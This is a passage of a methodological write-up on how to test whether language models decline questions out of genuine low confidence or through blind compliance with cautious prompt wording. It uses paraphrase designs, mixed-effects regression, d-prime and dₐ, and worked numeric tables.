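Those results are for accuracy, and declining is much more sensitive to wording. With one version of Kumaran and colleagues' threshold instruction, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions at most of the thresholds, but with 13 of 20 paraphrases it declined over 80% at the highest threshold. The pilot therefore has to measure directly how much the rate of declining varies with wording.

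Ten paraphrases of each instruction would be a sensible start, and more are feasible, since the dataset behind *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) has 100 prompt variants for each of its subjects. With 1,200 questions, ten paraphrases in each of seven conditions, and 20 forced answers per question, the whole test takes 108,000 short replies.

Messing requires paraphrases to keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same. Moon's instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" changes the format, so by that rule it is not a paraphrase and would need its own condition.

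The researcher should report results for every paraphrase, not just the average. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared published scores for text-embedding models with the scores from many other prompts, and found that a single prompt's score can be unrepresentatively high or low. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes differences in average results between wordings from differences in results for the same question across wordings. Both measures are useful here because two paraphrases might each lead a model to decline 30% of questions, but not the same 30%. If paraphrases only move the model's threshold for declining, the questions declined under a milder paraphrase should mostly be among those declined under a stricter one.

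### The regression

Confidence should be measured in the forced condition. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with stated thresholds, the threshold and GPT-4o's confidence from the plain version both helped predict declining. When they instead measured confidence using the probabilities from the threshold prompt itself, it predicted declining almost completely and the threshold seemed to have little effect. Those probabilities already reflected the decision to decline, so using them would make even a model that was following the wording appear to be acting on its confidence.

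The regression predicts the log-odds of declining, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of declining to the chance of answering. The log-odds are 0 when the chance of declining is 50%, about 2 when it is 88% and about −2 when it is 12%.

log-odds of declining = a + bC + gW + hWC + question effect + paraphrase effect

C is the model's confidence on a question minus its average confidence across all questions. W is 0 for the neutral option and 1 for a caution. Each caution and each of the other conditions has its own g and h.

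- a is the log-odds of declining a question of average confidence when the option is neutral.
- b is the effect of confidence under the neutral option. It is negative if the model declines less when it is surer.
- g is how much the caution raises the log-odds of declining at average confidence.
- h is how much the caution changes the effect of confidence. Because b is negative, a positive h means that confidence matters less under caution.

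The question effect accounts for questions that the model often declines in every condition, perhaps because they concern a sensitive subject. The paraphrase effect accounts for wordings that are unusually strong or weak. The effect of confidence should also be free to vary between paraphrases, because otherwise one odd paraphrase could make h look more certain than it is.

To see why h matters, suppose that average confidence is 60%, a is −1.5 and b is −5, with confidence measured from 0 to 1. This value of b is close to the −4.87 that Kumaran and colleagues found for GPT-4o under their warning. Suppose also that one caution raises the threshold for answering, while another makes the model decline half the time regardless of its confidence and behave normally otherwise.

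| Confidence when forced to answer | Declined, neutral option | Declined, higher threshold | Declined, half blind compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 60% | 18% | 62% | 59% |
| 90% | 5% | 27% | 52% |
| g | – | 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| h | – | 0 | about 3.3 |

The two kinds of caution have nearly the same effect on questions of average confidence, so g can't be used to tell them apart. They differ at 90% confidence, where the compliant model still declines half the questions. With the higher threshold, h is zero, and the model declines half the time at 70% confidence instead of 30%.

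*Represented but misread* reports a shift of this kind, which varied little in size from text to text. Stating a different base rate, meaning how common one kind of text was, moved base models' judgements by an average of 0.18 to 1.40 in log-odds, depending on the model.

The regression only approximates blind compliance, because its curve falls towards zero at high confidence and a compliant model's declines level off. A second version can add a floor:

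share declined = q + (1 − q) × (share predicted by confidence)

Here q is the share of questions the model declines regardless of its confidence, 50% in the example. Estimating q requires many known questions, because this minimum decline rate is easy to see only on those questions.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for regressions of this general type, which they call generalized linear mixed models. One advantage of these regressions is that they separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%, but results on the same question varied more from try to try on one task than on the other. Similarly, a model that declines 30% of the time may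 always decline the same 30% of questions, or it may decline each question on 30% of tries. The second pattern suggests that the model is following the wording regardless of the question.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a similar regression to check whether presenting a request as a test affected refusals differently across versions of a model. Its interaction, the counterpart of h, was 0.67, which multiplies the odds of refusing by 1.9. According to the paper, its quick fitting method can understate the uncertainty when there are few questions, so a slower, more exact method is worth the time.

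### Three results from the same starting point

The regression depends on a good measure of confidence. D-prime and forced-answer accuracy don't, so they provide a separate check. Suppose a model gets 600 of the 1,000 answerable questions right when forced to choose among four options. With the neutral option, it declines 7% of the questions it would get right and 31% of those it would get wrong, for a d-prime of 1. These are the results of three different effects of caution:

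| | Declined, would be right | Declined, would be wrong | d-prime | Forced-answer accuracy, extra declines | Forced-answer accuracy, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral option | 7% | 31% | 1.0 | – | 67% |
| Caution stops guessing | 15% | 69% | 1.5 | 25% | 80% |
| Caution raises the threshold | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 49% | 77% |
| Caution is obeyed blindly half the time | 53% | 65% | 0.3 | 67% | 67% |

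The first result follows from the correction for lucky guesses. Under this correction, a model that gets 600 questions right knows 467 answers and guesses at 533, getting 133 of those right by luck. It would produce the starting point if it declined 31% of its guesses and nothing it knew. If caution raises that share to 69%, the model declines 92 of the questions it would get right, all of them lucky guesses. D-prime rises because the model declines more of its guesses while still answering every question it knows.

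In the second result, the threshold moves by one standard deviation of confidence. The z values of the shares declined rise from −1.5 and −0.5 to −0.5 and 0.5, so the difference between them, d-prime, is still 1.

Under blind compliance, the model automatically declines half of all questions and treats the other half as before. It therefore declines about 53% of the questions it would have answered correctly (50% plus half of 7%) and about 65% of those it would have answered incorrectly (50% plus half of 31%). The extra declines are a random sample of the questions the model had been answering, so forced-answer accuracy is the same on them as on the questions it still answers.

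Every question the model declines in this test is a floater, because the model also answered it in the forced condition. The extra declines are the floaters that the cautious wording adds. With ten paraphrases of each prompt, a question that the model declines under two neutral paraphrases and seven cautious ones should count as half an extra decline. The researcher uses these weights to average the accuracy of the forced answers to the extra declines. That average is then compared with chance and with the model's accuracy on the questions it still answers.

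With 1,000 questions and one paraphrase, the margin of error on a change in d-prime is about 0.26, so a fall from 1 to 0.3 would be clear. A researcher can estimate this margin by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating d-prime for both conditions each time. *AgentAbstain* used this method for the change in criterion between two DeepSeek models, which it estimated at 0.27 with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.41.

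### Why one strength of caution isn't enough

Each prompt condition can be plotted as a point, with the share of declined questions among those the model would have answered correctly on the vertical axis and the share among those it would have answered wrongly on the horizontal axis. If cautious wording shifts the model's confidence threshold, the points follow a curve that bows away from the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. If the model complies regardless of confidence, the points follow a straight line from the neutral prompt's point to (100%, 100%), because a model that always complies declines every question.

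| Caution | Threshold moves: right, wrong | d-prime | Share obeyed blindly | Blind compliance: right, wrong | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7%, 31% | 1.0 | 0% | 7%, 31% | 1.0 |
| Mild | 16%, 50% | 1.0 | 25% | 30%, 48% | 0.5 |
| Medium | 31%, 69% | 1.0 | 50% | 53%, 65% | 0.3 |
| Strong | 50%, 84% | 1.0 | 75% | 77%, 83% | 0.2 |

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a study of how people judge arguments, explains the link with the regression. The points stay on one curve if a change in conditions adds the same amount to both groups on the transformed scale, and fall on separate curves if the amounts differ, which is an interaction.

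If the test has only the neutral and medium conditions, a fall in d-prime from 1.0 to 0.3 could have other explanations. The caution might have made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Or confidence might vary more among wrong answers than among right ones, in which case d-prime can fall even if only the threshold moves.

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, examined the second problem with simulated memory tests. In each simulation, two groups had equally good memories but differed in their readiness to say they recognised an item. D-prime and other common measures showed false differences in memory far too often. More data makes this worse because the false difference becomes easier to detect.

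They recommend a measure that allows for unequal widths:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(share declined, would be wrong) − s × z(share declined, would be right)]

The slope s is the width of the would-be-right curve divided by the width of the would-be-wrong curve. In memory research, the corresponding ratio is typically about 0.8. If s were 0.8, moving the threshold from the same starting point would change the shares from (7%, 31%) to (31%, 62%). D-prime would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, while dₐ would stay at 0.77.

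Estimating s from the declines could hide compliance, though. A curve with a slope of 0.57 passes through both the starting point and (53%, 65%), so with only two conditions, blind compliance would look like unequal widths. The other strengths help separate blind compliance from unequal widths. When the model declines 30% of the would-be-right questions, the curve predicts that it will decline 52% of the would-be-wrong ones, while blind compliance predicts 48%. When it declines 77% of the would-be-right questions, the predictions are 78% and 83%. A test with 400 would-be-wrong questions could miss differences this small.

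A better approach is to draw the expected curve from the forced condition, where the model cannot decline. For each possible confidence cut-off, the researcher plots the shares of right and wrong answers that fall below it. A model that applies a sharp threshold to its confidence should land on this curve at every strength of caution, however widely confidence varies among right and wrong answers, while a compliant model will fall below the curve.

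GPT-4o's results under the warning were far below such a curve. Kumaran and colleagues report that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.90, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.8 if the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers are equally wide. With a sharp threshold set to decline 56.6% of the questions, it would have declined about 36% of those it would get right and 93% of those it would get wrong. Its totals suggest the actual rates were closer to 53% and 63%. Some of the gap must come from its gradual threshold, and doubts about whether the questions had correct options may have added to it. Blind compliance could also have contributed, but we can't tell how much from a single strength of warning.

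Another useful measure is the forced-answer accuracy on the questions that each stronger caution adds to the declines. If the threshold rises in the example, this accuracy is 42% for the mild caution, 54% for the medium and 66% for the strong, because the model withholds answers it is increasingly confident in. Under blind compliance, it is 67% at every step.

### What each view predicts

| Measure | The model was already unsure | The model follows the wording | The threshold rises |
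|---|---|---|---|
| Extra declines under caution | Mostly unknown questions | Known, borderline and unknown questions alike | The next least confident questions |
| Forced-answer accuracy of the extra declines | About chance | The same as the questions still answered | Above chance, below the questions still answered |
| Accuracy of the questions still answered | Rises | Stays the same | Rises |
| d-prime | Rises | Falls | Stays the same |
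| b (confidence) | Negative | Near zero if the option alone triggers declining | Negative |
| g (caution) | Positive | Positive | Positive, larger for stronger cautions |
| h (caution × confidence) | Negative | Positive | About zero |
| Path as caution increases | Steep line that ends when the model declines every guess | Straight line to (100%, 100%) | Curve drawn from forced-answer confidence |
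| Encouragement to guess | Adds answers that are right about as often as chance | Reduces declining at every level of confidence | Adds the surest of the declined questions first |
| "Cerulean" beside "I don't know" | Rarely chosen | Often chosen, if any extra option will do | Rarely chosen |
| Irrelevant instruction | No effect | An effect, if any added text will do | No effect |
| Spread between paraphrases | Small | Large, and tied to particular words | Along one curve |
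| Unanswerable questions | More declines if the model recognises them | As large an increase as on answerable ones | More declines where confidence is low |

The first and third views can make the same predictions when the threshold is low. With four options, a model that is purely guessing has a confidence of about 25%. If a mild caution raises the threshold from below that level to just above it, the extra questions the model declines will all be ones it would have guessed on. A strong caution that raises the threshold to 80% will also make it decline many questions it would probably get right. The same model could therefore fit the first view under a mild caution and the third under a strong one, which is another reason to test several strengths.

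Compliance can occur together with either of the others. For instance, a model might raise its threshold and also decline a tenth of all questions regardless of its confidence. The regression with a floor can estimate both effects, and the known questions will show whether the model declines even when it knows the answer.

### How the test could mislead

Some declines look like lost knowledge when the model's correct answer was only a lucky guess. Shuffling the options reveals guessing by position, but not a baseless preference for a particular name, which the model will pick wherever it appears. If such preferences fall on the four options equally often, they produce three consistently wrong answers for each consistently right one. So with 120 consistently wrong answers, up to 40 of the consistently right ones could be luck.

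Chance accuracy may also be higher than 25%, because a model can often rule out an option such as "Golden Gate". Showing the model the four options without the question would give a better estimate of how often it can pick the right one without knowing the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues warned models that some questions might have no correct answer. A false warning like this can give a model a separate reason to decline. Including unanswerable questions in the set would make the warning true, and a researcher could then test it as a separate condition. Cautions about losing points should also match how the researcher scores the replies.

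Choosing the most effective paraphrase exaggerates the effect of caution. If the effects of the paraphrases have a standard deviation of 10 points, the strongest of 20 will typically exceed their average by about 19 points. Kumaran and colleagues chose Gemma's prompt this way because they needed one that made the model decline to answer. That was reasonable for studying thresholds, but it can't show what a typical wording does. A researcher who has to select paraphrases should do so with one set of questions and run the test on another.

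The wording of a question can reveal that it is unanswerable. A classifier that sees only the words of each question, like the one Wagner used, should score close to 0.5 at telling answerable from unanswerable questions. If the classifier does much better, the language model may be declining a style of question. Invented names can also distort the test, even when the sentences otherwise match. In one of Wagner's checks, a small Gemma model answered the same factual questions about real and non-existent countries, and its output confidence separated the two with a score of 0.90, far better than on other unanswerable questions. Wagner attributes this to the model being less confident about names it recognises as fictional.

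A poor measure of confidence can make a careful model look compliant. If half the variation in measured confidence is noise, b will be roughly half its true size, and declining will seem less related to confidence than it is. Accuracy on the questions the model declines only after the cautious prompt reveals the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the confidence measure. If the model's answers without that prompt are much less accurate on those questions than on the ones it still answers, it isn't choosing which to decline at random, even if b is small.

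Output probabilities are an especially unreliable measure of confidence for models that reason before they reply. The written reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it, so the chosen option may get a probability near 100% even if the reasoning expressed a lot of doubt. The share of the 20 forced runs that end in the same answer is a better measure for these models, and it also works for commercial models whose developers don't disclose probabilities.
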